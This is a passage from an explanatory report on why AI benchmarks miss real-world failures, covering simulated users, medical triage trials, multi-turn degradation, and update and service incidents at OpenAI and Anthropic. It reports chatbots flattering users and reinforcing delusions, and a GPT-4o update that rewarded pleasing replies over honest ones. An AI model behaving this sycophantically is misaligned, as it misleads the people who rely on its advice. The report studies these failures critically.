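Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4o an MMLU question, told it to write as a real user would and let it talk to the model under test until it was ready to answer. Without special training, the simulated user was too good, with perfect scores on many questions that real people often got wrong. The researchers then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159.

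The table shows the correlation between each method's results and people's accuracy on individual questions.

| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, untrained | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, trained | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulated user was a worse guide than giving the model the full question and reading what it wrote. Training improved the simulated user a lot, but for Llama the trained version was only slightly better than the free-text test, which needs no simulated conversation. The trained version's predictions for individual questions were still off by 15 to 17 points on average. It was also tested on new questions with the same two models, so the results don't show whether it could predict how well people would do with a newer model.

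Bean and colleagues had less success with an untrained simulated patient, again played by GPT-4o. They told the model it had no medical knowledge, asked it to use everyday language and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did.

The simulated patients also varied much less than real people given the same scenario. Each combination of scenario and model was tested with ten simulated patients, and in 26 of the 30 combinations either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

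Scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were not reliably hard for people. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' results had no relationship to people's, although ten scenarios per model are too few to rule out a modest one. Bean and colleagues conclude that safety tests need real people. Given the ChatBench results, a simulated patient trained on real conversations might do better, but someone would first have to collect those conversations.

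### Would newer models do better?

The most obvious objection to the medical trial is that its models are old, since participants used them between August and October 2024. The Star reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times the company had since retired the GPT-4o version in the study and that its newer models were significantly better at health questions. According to OpenAI's own data, the newer models were also about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

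That addresses one of the trial's main problems, since over half of the conversations the researchers read closely began with missing information. But the number of questions a model asks is a poor guide to whether they are the right ones. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) compared models with resident physicians who questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The physicians diagnosed 48% of cases correctly and the models 27%, and the physicians needed 40% fewer turns. The model that asked the least stopped after five turns and got 25% right. A simulated patient may answer more helpfully than a real one, so both groups may do worse with real patients.

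Other evidence on newer models comes from tests without users. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 written cases to 22 ChatGPT models. The best, o1-mini, chose the right level of care 74% of the time. Newer models were no better overall, but reasoning models got better at recognizing cases people could treat at home.

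In the widely reported study *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. But they had told it to answer with a letter from A to D and not to ask any questions, and the 52% figure comes from only four cases, each in 16 variants.

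Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the format had affected the result. They didn't have access to ChatGPT Health, so they used other models. In one test, they gave five models the same description of an asthma attack, 25 times with lettered options and 25 times letting them answer in their own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option by letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times in its own words. GPT-5.2 recommended it four times by letter and all 25 times in its own words. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

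The team's larger test suggests that exam formats make chatbots look better than they are, although that result might suggest the opposite. On the original 60 cases, six models scored 81.8% with the exam-style prompt and 78.7% when they gave free-text answers to messages written as a patient might write them. On the four emergency cases, they seemed to recommend too little urgency 17% of the time with the exam-style prompt and 50% of the time in free text.

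Much of that increase may come from the scoring. In every free-text answer that counted as too relaxed, the model had advised the patient to see someone the same day. The graders had to choose between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", and they chose the former. In 60% of the free-text answers, the model also told the patient to seek more urgent care if a particular check or symptom called for it. A patient in a real chat could report back, but a test that ends after one message can't show whether they would or what the model would then advise.

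There are reasons to expect newer models to get more information out of people, but better answers to written cases don't show that they do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague worry and a case that is ready to answer. Any test that starts with a finished case leaves out this gap.

### Would real patients do better?

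The participants in Bean's trial were also pretending to be ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on medical AI at Stanford, told the New York Times that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. A patient with gallstones knows where it hurts without looking it up in a page of text, and can answer follow-up questions that the scenario doesn't cover. A real patient would probably also try harder than a participant paid £2.25.

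Real illness can make communication harder too. Nathalie Volkheimer, a user experience specialist at the University of North Carolina, told VentureBeat that someone in blinding pain wouldn't write great prompts, and that patients sometimes hide things out of embarrassment. The control group faced the same artificial task, so pretending alone doesn't explain why people with chatbots did worse at identifying conditions. The trial still can't rule out that real patients would benefit more from a chatbot than from a search engine.

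Some 2026 studies have moved closer to real care. In one, at a single hospital, Google's chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients while doctors watched. The doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), but the study had no comparison group.

Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested an AI agent that followed a structured routine to help people prepare for a doctor's visit, with 802 US participants in the Google Health app. Both clinicians and participants rated the agent higher than the control. The result is more encouraging than Bean's and suggests that a product's design can help people get more from a model. But the task was easier in one important respect, because the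 participants were preparing to see a doctor and didn't have to decide on their own whether they needed one.

Clinicians' and participants' ratings in that study were not significantly correlated, so a conversation that participants found helpful was not necessarily one that clinicians thought was good. Similarly, in the Oxford trial, participants who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical questions, even though they had done worse at identifying what was wrong.

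## What appears only over long conversations and repeated use

In the summer of 2025, newspapers described users whose delusions had grown during hours-long conversations with chat assistants. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Peter Kirgis, Ben Hawriluk and colleagues tested how ChatGPT behaves when a troubled user keeps talking, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

### Twenty turns with ChatGPT

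The team tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each through both the API and the chat interface, with the same 14 opening messages. In one, the user has slept for two hours and believes the building's elevators are responding to their thoughts. In another, the user suspects that someone is staging the news about UFOs. Kimi K2, an openly released Chinese model, wrote the user's messages. The team instructed it to be trusting and to let the chatbot lead it into delusional thinking, but not to start that thinking itself. For the chat interface, research assistants copied every message by hand, using temporary chats so nothing carried over between conversations.

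Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each reply. They looked for four harmful behaviors, including sycophancy and treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, including disagreement and referral to outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several instances. The table shows the human graders' average total per reply.

| Behavior | 4o, API | 4o, chat | 5, API | 5, chat |
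|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All helpful behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Disagreement | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Referral to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

The chat interface usually did slightly worse than the API on standard benchmarks, but in these conversations ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API. Testing only the API would suggest that ChatGPT-5 had cut harmful behavior by 85%, but the reduction in the chat interface was 69%. ChatGPT-5's differences between the chat interface and the API could be due to chance, because each was tested with only 14 conversations.

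In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred the user to help about equally often, but at different times. ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked around the fourth turn and then declined. ChatGPT-5 made few at first and more as the conversation went on, until near the end, which is better for a user whose state is getting worse. The two models reinforced delusions to a similar degree in the first few turns, but ChatGPT-5 did so less than ChatGPT-4o in the second half. A test that stopped after one or two replies would have missed most of ChatGPT-5's improvement on this measure.

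The grades are rough. The two human graders' scores correlated at 0.41 across all eight behaviors and at 0.52 for the harmful and helpful totals. The graders agreed fairly well on referrals to help (0.68) and hardly at all on harmful advice (0.09), so the finding about the timing of referrals is more reliable than any comparison of harmful advice. The main results held whether the team used the human grades or GPT-5's.

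Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5's API with mid-August results from SpiralBench, the automated benchmark on which they had based their audit. Both sets of results covered the same 14 openings. By GPT-5's grades, harmful behavior outweighed helpful behavior about ten to one in August, and by October the ratio had reversed. The human graders put the October ratio at only 2.6 to one, so GPT-5's grades may exaggerate the swing. The API model had the same name both times, but OpenAI points that name at whichever version ChatGPT is currently using.

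The audit tested two models with a simulated user who may be easier to lead than most people. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested newer models on real users' messages, checking for unwanted behavior such as a flattering tone. Models ranked much the same on whole conversations as on opening messages, with a correlation of 0.73. But Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell from fifth and sixth place to 11th and 14th, mainly because they flattered users and talked as if they were human far more often in the longer test. At each turn, the model received the real conversation up to that point, including replies it hadn't written, so the test can't measure how far a model would drift by building on its own replies.

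### What an average over answers leaves out

Suppose 3% of an assistant's replies contain a serious mistake. Its average score is 97%, and a conversation with 20 replies contains 0.6 mistakes on average. The share of conversations without any mistakes depends on how the mistakes are spread:

| How mistakes are spread | Conversations with no mistakes |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same conversation | 40% |
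| Independently of each other | 54% |
| All in the same few conversations, where every reply is wrong | 97% |

The average is the same in all three cases, but users would have very different experiences. The average also doesn't depend on the order of the turns, so moving every referral to help from turn 18 to turn 4 wouldn't change it. A single-response benchmark captures even less, because each question starts a new conversation, with no later turns and no earlier mistakes for the model to build on.

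### One request in several messages

People often explain what they want bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces to measure how much worse models perform when they receive instructions this way. They first released the study in 2025, and the 15 models they tested date from then.

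One of the instructions is a school math problem. Jay wants 60 snowballs for a fight with his sister and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will he need? Eight snowballs melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The split version has five pieces:

| Piece | What it adds | What a model could work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question of how long Jay needs | Nothing yet |
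| 2 | He will be fighting his sister | Nothing yet |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | Nothing yet |
| 4 | He wants 60 | 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours |
| 5 | 2 melt every 15 minutes | 60 ÷ (20 − 8) = 5 hours |

A model that answers "three hours" after the fourth piece has to abandon that answer when it learns about the melting.

In the experiment, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best. The model under test could answer at any point and was scored on its best attempt, so it had more chances than with the full instruction. As a control, the researchers also listed all the pieces in one message.

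When the pieces came as a list in one message, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording did little harm. When the pieces came in separate messages, scores fell by an average of 39% in relative terms, and every model got worse on every task. GPT-4.1's average over the six tasks, for example, fell from 76 points to 49.

One of the tasks was coding, with problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark. The table gives some of the scores in percent.

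| Model | Full instruction | List in one message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| o3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

In programming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored eight points below OpenAI's o3 when the instructions came all at once, but almost 13 points above it when they were split across messages. Someone who explains a program step by step would have chosen the wrong model by relying on the usual score. Large gaps in ability still showed up when instructions were split. Over all six tasks, GPT-4.1 beat the small Llama 3.1 8B by 76 to 43 on full instructions and by 49 to 25 on split ones.

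### Lost ability or lost consistency

A model's score can drop because it can no longer do some tasks or because it does them less consistently. To tell these two causes apart, Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly what the model achieves on a good run, and unreliability as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

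They illustrate this with two imaginary models that both average a 60% success rate on the same ten tasks. One solves six of the tasks every time and never solves the other four, so its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. The other solves nine of the tasks in six or seven of ten runs and never solves the tenth, so its aptitude and unreliability are both 90. Users of the first model can learn which tasks to avoid, but users of the second can't predict when it will fail.

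Splitting the instruction lowered the models' average aptitude from about 76 to 65 and raised their unreliability from about 24 to 50. Turning off most of the randomness in their answers made the models much more reliable when they received the full instruction, but unreliability was still around 30 when the instruction was split.

The conclusion that models mostly lost consistency depends on a generous definition of aptitude. On a task graded right or wrong, two successes in ten runs are enough for full marks for aptitude. A model that dropped from ten successes to two would therefore show no loss of aptitude, even though a person who asked once would probably get a wrong answer.

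Early answers seem to be part of the problem. In the coding and math tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. The tasks in the two groups may have differed, so this doesn't prove that answering early caused the failures. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models misjudge what the user wants but haven't lost any capability. The result is the same for the user, but if they are right, better clarification could fix much of the problem.

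Few people would reveal a request in such small pieces, so the researchers tried splitting some instructions into just two. GPT-4o's unreliability still rose from 19 to 49. The researchers believe real conversations go worse than their simulated ones because real users get confused or give up. But real users can also point out a wrong answer, which the simulated user rarely did.

Repeating all the requirements at the end of the conversation raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when given the same list in a new chat. A user whose chat has gone wrong is therefore better off starting a new one with all the requirements in one message.

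### Where newer models stand

Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with old and new models. The table shows how many points each model lost when the instruction came in pieces.

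| Model | Points lost |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% fewer points than GPT-4o, but most of the loss remains. The researchers limited replies to 1,000 tokens, which may have hurt models that do better when they can write more.

They also tested whether a model's own earlier replies make its final answer worse. They took finished conversations, replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, so the earlier replies probably explain a small part of the loss.

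In some conversations, though, a single reply mattered a great deal. Li and colleagues picked 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when given the full instruction at once, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. With about six tries per conversation, some would have improved by luck, but in a check on one of the models, the replacements helped more than generating the replies again.

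Looking up information doesn't remove the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran 1.5 million simulated conversations in which ten models answered questions that required combining several facts. Answer quality fell by 17% when the models relied on their own knowledge and by 11.7% when they could search a collection of documents. Search improved the answers overall, so the 11.7% drop was slightly larger in points (5.1 compared with 4.0). The search method that did best on full questions also lost the most points.

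Some systems handle split questions much better than others. In *SCB* (2026), a test of older voice models, one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 85.0% on full questions to 55.0% on split ones, while GPT-4o Realtime rose from 70.0% to 76.6%. Training can also help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B improved from 44.7% to 71.7% on split instructions after training that taught it, among other things, to answer only once it had enough information.

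Scores also fall in tests that use follow-up questions rather than split ones, but the drop is harder to interpret. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used series of questions from real patients. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. Claude Haiku led GPT-4o by 14 points on the first question and by less than two on the second. *ThReadMed-QA* did not also ask the follow-up questions on their own, so the drop may simply mean that they are harder.

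*ToolTurns* (2026) found a smaller drop for Claude Opus 4.8, from 74.7% on the first request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. The AI judge didn't have some of the evidence from earlier in the conversation, so it may have marked down answers that correctly reused that evidence. Opus 4.8 had the highest score at both points, so anyone choosing by first-request score in this test would have picked the best model for a longer conversation.

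### Losing track of earlier messages

Some users in the Awan survey complained that assistants lost track of earlier instructions. Information can drop out of a model's context, which is the text it can use when writing a reply, or stay there but have too little influence on the answer.

Laban and colleagues saw the second problem in a task where each user message added new documents and the model updated its summary. After eight messages, 20% of the citations were to documents from the last message and 13% to those from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that 18 models became less reliable as their input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells search technology that helps developers keep inputs short, so it has an interest in that result.

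When a conversation gets too long, some software compacts it, replacing earlier messages with a shorter version. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether models could still use earlier evidence in long conversations and after compaction. GPT-5 was almost completely stable, answering 76 of 100 questions correctly at every stage. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse as the conversation grew, and slightly worse again after compaction. But a small Qwen model recovered 26 answers after compaction that it had lost in the long conversation, possibly because the shorter text brought the evidence back into view.

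Remembering too much can also be a problem. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that leading models sometimes keep following a request after the user has withdrawn or changed it. For example, a user who plans to serve fish for dinner and then decides against it could still get a salmon recipe. A test that only checks whether the model remembers the mention of fish would count this as a success.

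### Ratings after people have used the answer

Even a complete transcript doesn't show whether the advice turned out to be good. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people install a browser extension for two weeks. It prompted them to rate conversations on topics such as homework, shopping and travel, first right after the conversation and again when a related email appeared in their Gmail account.

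The extension recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 got both ratings, about 44 hours apart on average. The table shows how many ratings changed.

| Rating | Changed | Higher later | Lower later | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

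Most changes were for the worse, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and even that is weak evidence. If the five tests were independent, there would be a 23% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 even with no real change in any rating. The fall in clarity was not significant, although all 29 clarity ratings that changed went down, because those ratings came from only eight people and so are not independent.

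Interviews give a better idea of why people changed their minds. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. Another followed a recipe, needed YouTube to make sense of it and ended up with less food than expected, although that conversation wasn't among the rated ones.

However, the second ratings don't always reflect experience with the advice. The extension looked for emails on the same topic with similar wording, so a hotel's newsletter might have triggered a question about a trip the person never took. Also, 69% of the recorded conversations were about homework, and an email is weak evidence of whether an explanation was right.

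Taking part in the study may also have made people more critical. One participant said the repeated questions had drawn attention to how readily the chatbot agreed. A comparison group that rated the answers again after two days without following the advice would help separate the effect of following it from the effect of being asked twice.

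## Updates and faults that tests did not catch

An assistant can change from one day to the next while its name stays the same, as Kirgis and colleagues saw with ChatGPT-5's API. Sometimes the company has trained the model further or replaced it. Sometimes it has kept the model but changed the product around it, for example with a new system prompt or default setting. And sometimes a fault in the computers running the model has made its answers worse. Users may not be able to tell these causes apart, but each needs a different kind of test.

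| What changed | Example | When a benchmark could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | If it measures the behavior that changed |
| The product | Settings and instructions in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding tool), March–April 2026 | If it runs through the product instead of the API |
| The service | Faults on Anthropic's servers, August–September 2025 | If it runs on the live servers often enough to hit the faulty ones |

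Nearly all the detail about these incidents comes from the companies themselves, which have the records but also a reputation to protect.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o. It expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company knew it had a problem. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

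The update had gone through OpenAI's usual checks, including an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Math, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No measure of sycophancy |
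| Expert testers | How the model feels in conversation | Some felt it was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of training changes. In the last stage of training, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

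An invented example shows how that can happen. A user plans to quit a secure job to sell candles, and the model has two possible replies. The last two columns give each reply's total score when the main signal has 90% of the weight and when it has 60%.

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total at 90/10 | Total at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the risks | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
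| Calls the plan brilliant | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Switching from the first set of weights to the second makes training favor the flattering reply instead of the honest one, although neither signal's scores for the replies change.

OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

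The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this update because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings. If training pushes a model toward replies that earn a thumbs-up, the model will probably do well on a test that counts thumbs-ups, whether its replies are more helpful or just more pleasing. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying that the test lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail.

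Some expert testers had a vague sense that something was wrong with the update, but its results were good. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision. How wrong it was at the time depends on how often the testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they felt that way about most updates, their unease was weak evidence, but OpenAI's account doesn't include how often this happened.

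OpenAI said it would now block a release over problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination, even when A/B tests looked good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional trial phase for some updates and promised to announce even subtle changes. In its first statement, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure because people would have to judge an answer again after experiencing its consequences.

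By August, the company reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. Kirgis and colleagues' audit supports this, since ChatGPT-5 scored about half as high for sycophancy as ChatGPT-4o in the chat interface.

### GPT-5 and the loss of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a long list of benchmark results, including these from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025):

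| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5 score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition math, without tools | 94.6% |
| Aider Polyglot | Programming in several languages | 88% |
| MMMU | Questions that combine images and text | 84.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 74.9% |
| HealthBench Hard | Difficult health conversations | 46.2% |

The company added that "those gains show up in everyday use", and it had some evidence from a test much closer to ordinary use than a math competition. On anonymized prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic, with web search on, GPT-5's answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's.

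But the scores in the table came from tests at high reasoning effort. Effort varies in ChatGPT, and high is the most a user might get, according to a note on the method. Some of the leads were also tiny. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% on SWE-bench, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, so GPT-5 led by the equivalent of about two of the 477 tasks OpenAI used. The same article reports that GPT-5 fell short of competitors on some independent tests of abstract reasoning.

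In ChatGPT, GPT-5 combined a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The day after launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had stopped working for part of the previous day, which had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent.

A router can lower the quality of a product even if the models are unchanged. Suppose the reasoning model solves 90% of hard problems and the fast model solves 60%. The product will solve 90% if the router sends every hard problem to the reasoning model, but only 75% if it mistakenly sends half of them to the fast model. In both cases, the reasoning model will still score 90% on a benchmark that tests it directly.

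Other complaints were about the loss of older models. For signed-in users, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini all at once. Many paying customers asked for GPT-4o back, and OpenAI gave in within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. None of the benchmarks in the table measures warmth, or what people lose when a model they are used to is suddenly withdrawn.

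The protest doesn't show that most users found GPT-5 worse. OpenAI described the people who asked for GPT-4o as a subset of its subscribers, and satisfied users had little reason to write in. Some of what people missed may also have been the sycophancy that OpenAI had been trying to reduce since April. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o's style as people-pleasing, and OpenAI said at the GPT-5 launch that reducing sycophancy can sometimes make users less satisfied.

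But a warm model can still disagree with a user. OpenAI seems to have accepted this, because it gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. In its 2026 *Model release notes* entry for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI wrote that problems with tone, relevance and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks".

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o, since OpenAI had brought it back only for paying subscribers, who had to select it in place of the default. If the 0.1% refers to all users and one in 20 was paying, then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so each day. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked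 about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions before the deadline.

ChatGPT users lost access to GPT-4o between 12 and 14 February, but the model remained available through the API, so a researcher could have run the same benchmark on both dates and found no change. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, about six months after launching it, and removed GPT-5.1 on 11 March, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A buyer comparing chat assistants by published scores has to check that the products still include the models that were tested.

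### Three faults in Claude's service

While OpenAI was dealing with complaints about GPT-5, some Claude users began to report worse answers from models that Anthropic hadn't replaced. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults, which Sam McAllister described in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

| Fault | When it started | Models affected | When engineers fixed or reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|
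| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September, with the rollout complete by 18 September |
| Very unlikely text given a high probability | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| The most likely text sometimes discarded | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus |

The first fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read up to a million tokens at once. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

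The second came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and code contained obvious errors.

The third also affected how the model picked its next token. To save time, Anthropic's software used a shortcut to find the most likely tokens. Any mistakes were supposed to involve only the least likely of these, but a bug in the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for a chip) sometimes made the shortcut discard the most likely token. Suppose a model answering a question about Australia's capital gives Canberra a 97% probability, Sydney 2% and Melbourne 1%. If the software discards Canberra, the model will answer Sydney two times out of three.

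This bug was hard to find because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had also hidden it until August 2025, when the engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic has since replaced the shortcut with an exact but slightly less efficient method.

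The share of requests affected is a poor guide to how many people noticed. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even at the initial rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 44 requests would have had a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong server if each had been routed independently. But once one message in a conversation had gone to the wrong server, the next ones usually did too, so some people had a whole bad conversation while others saw nothing wrong.

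Users' exposure to the faults also depended on where they got the model. Customers who used Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud service had at most 0.18% of their requests misrouted, and those on Google's had less than 0.0004%. The other two faults didn't affect outside platforms, so a tester who reached Claude through Amazon or Google would probably have concluded that the complaints were unfounded.

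### Why complaints worked better than tests

Anthropic wrote that its tests "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted in Willison, 2025). One reason it gave was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. In a coding task, for example, a model might write a faulty line, see the error message and correct it. A test that checks only the finished program would record a success, even though the user would have seen the mistake.

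Averages hide rare faults too. Suppose a model gets 90% of a 1,000-question test right, but only 45% on a faulty server. If 0.8% of questions go to that server, the overall score drops by 0.36 points. Chance alone typically moves the score by about one point, so nobody would notice. If 16% go there, the score drops by 7.2 points, which is easy to see, but only if someone tests the live service while the fault is present. Anthropic said it would test its production systems continuously and use tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones.

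Users noticed the faults, but their complaints seemed to contradict each other because the faults overlapped and produced different symptoms in different places. When complaints surged on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read conversations that users hadn't reported. These rules protect people who discuss private matters with Claude, but they slowed the search for examples of the problem.

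In its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. The entry announcing the first fixes is dated 9 September, five weeks after the first fault began.

So user feedback supported OpenAI's bad update but helped Anthropic find its faults, probably because many people enjoy praise, at least at first, while nobody enjoys broken code or stray Thai characters. The kind of feedback also matters, since a thumbs-up is a quick reaction to one answer, but someone who writes in to say that Claude has become worse is comparing it with weeks or months of earlier use. Even in the GPT-4o case, user feedback was among the things OpenAI was monitoring when it recognized the problem two days after the rollout.

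More tests of the model's answers may not be enough. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, the same kind of small automatic check that HumanEval uses. His criticism is reasonable for the compiler bug, because checking that the most likely token is still on the list would be far more sensitive than a benchmark, which detects a fault only after the answers get worse. But the bug disappeared when engineers turned on their debugging tools, so such a check might have missed it too.

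Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Some users suspect companies of doing this, and they cannot check from outside. Their suspicion is understandable, because in the first fault a change in how Anthropic handled its traffic did make answers worse, although by accident.

### Similar complaints in 2026

Claude Code's users began complaining again in early March 2026. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the problem to three changes in its products.

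| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March – 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
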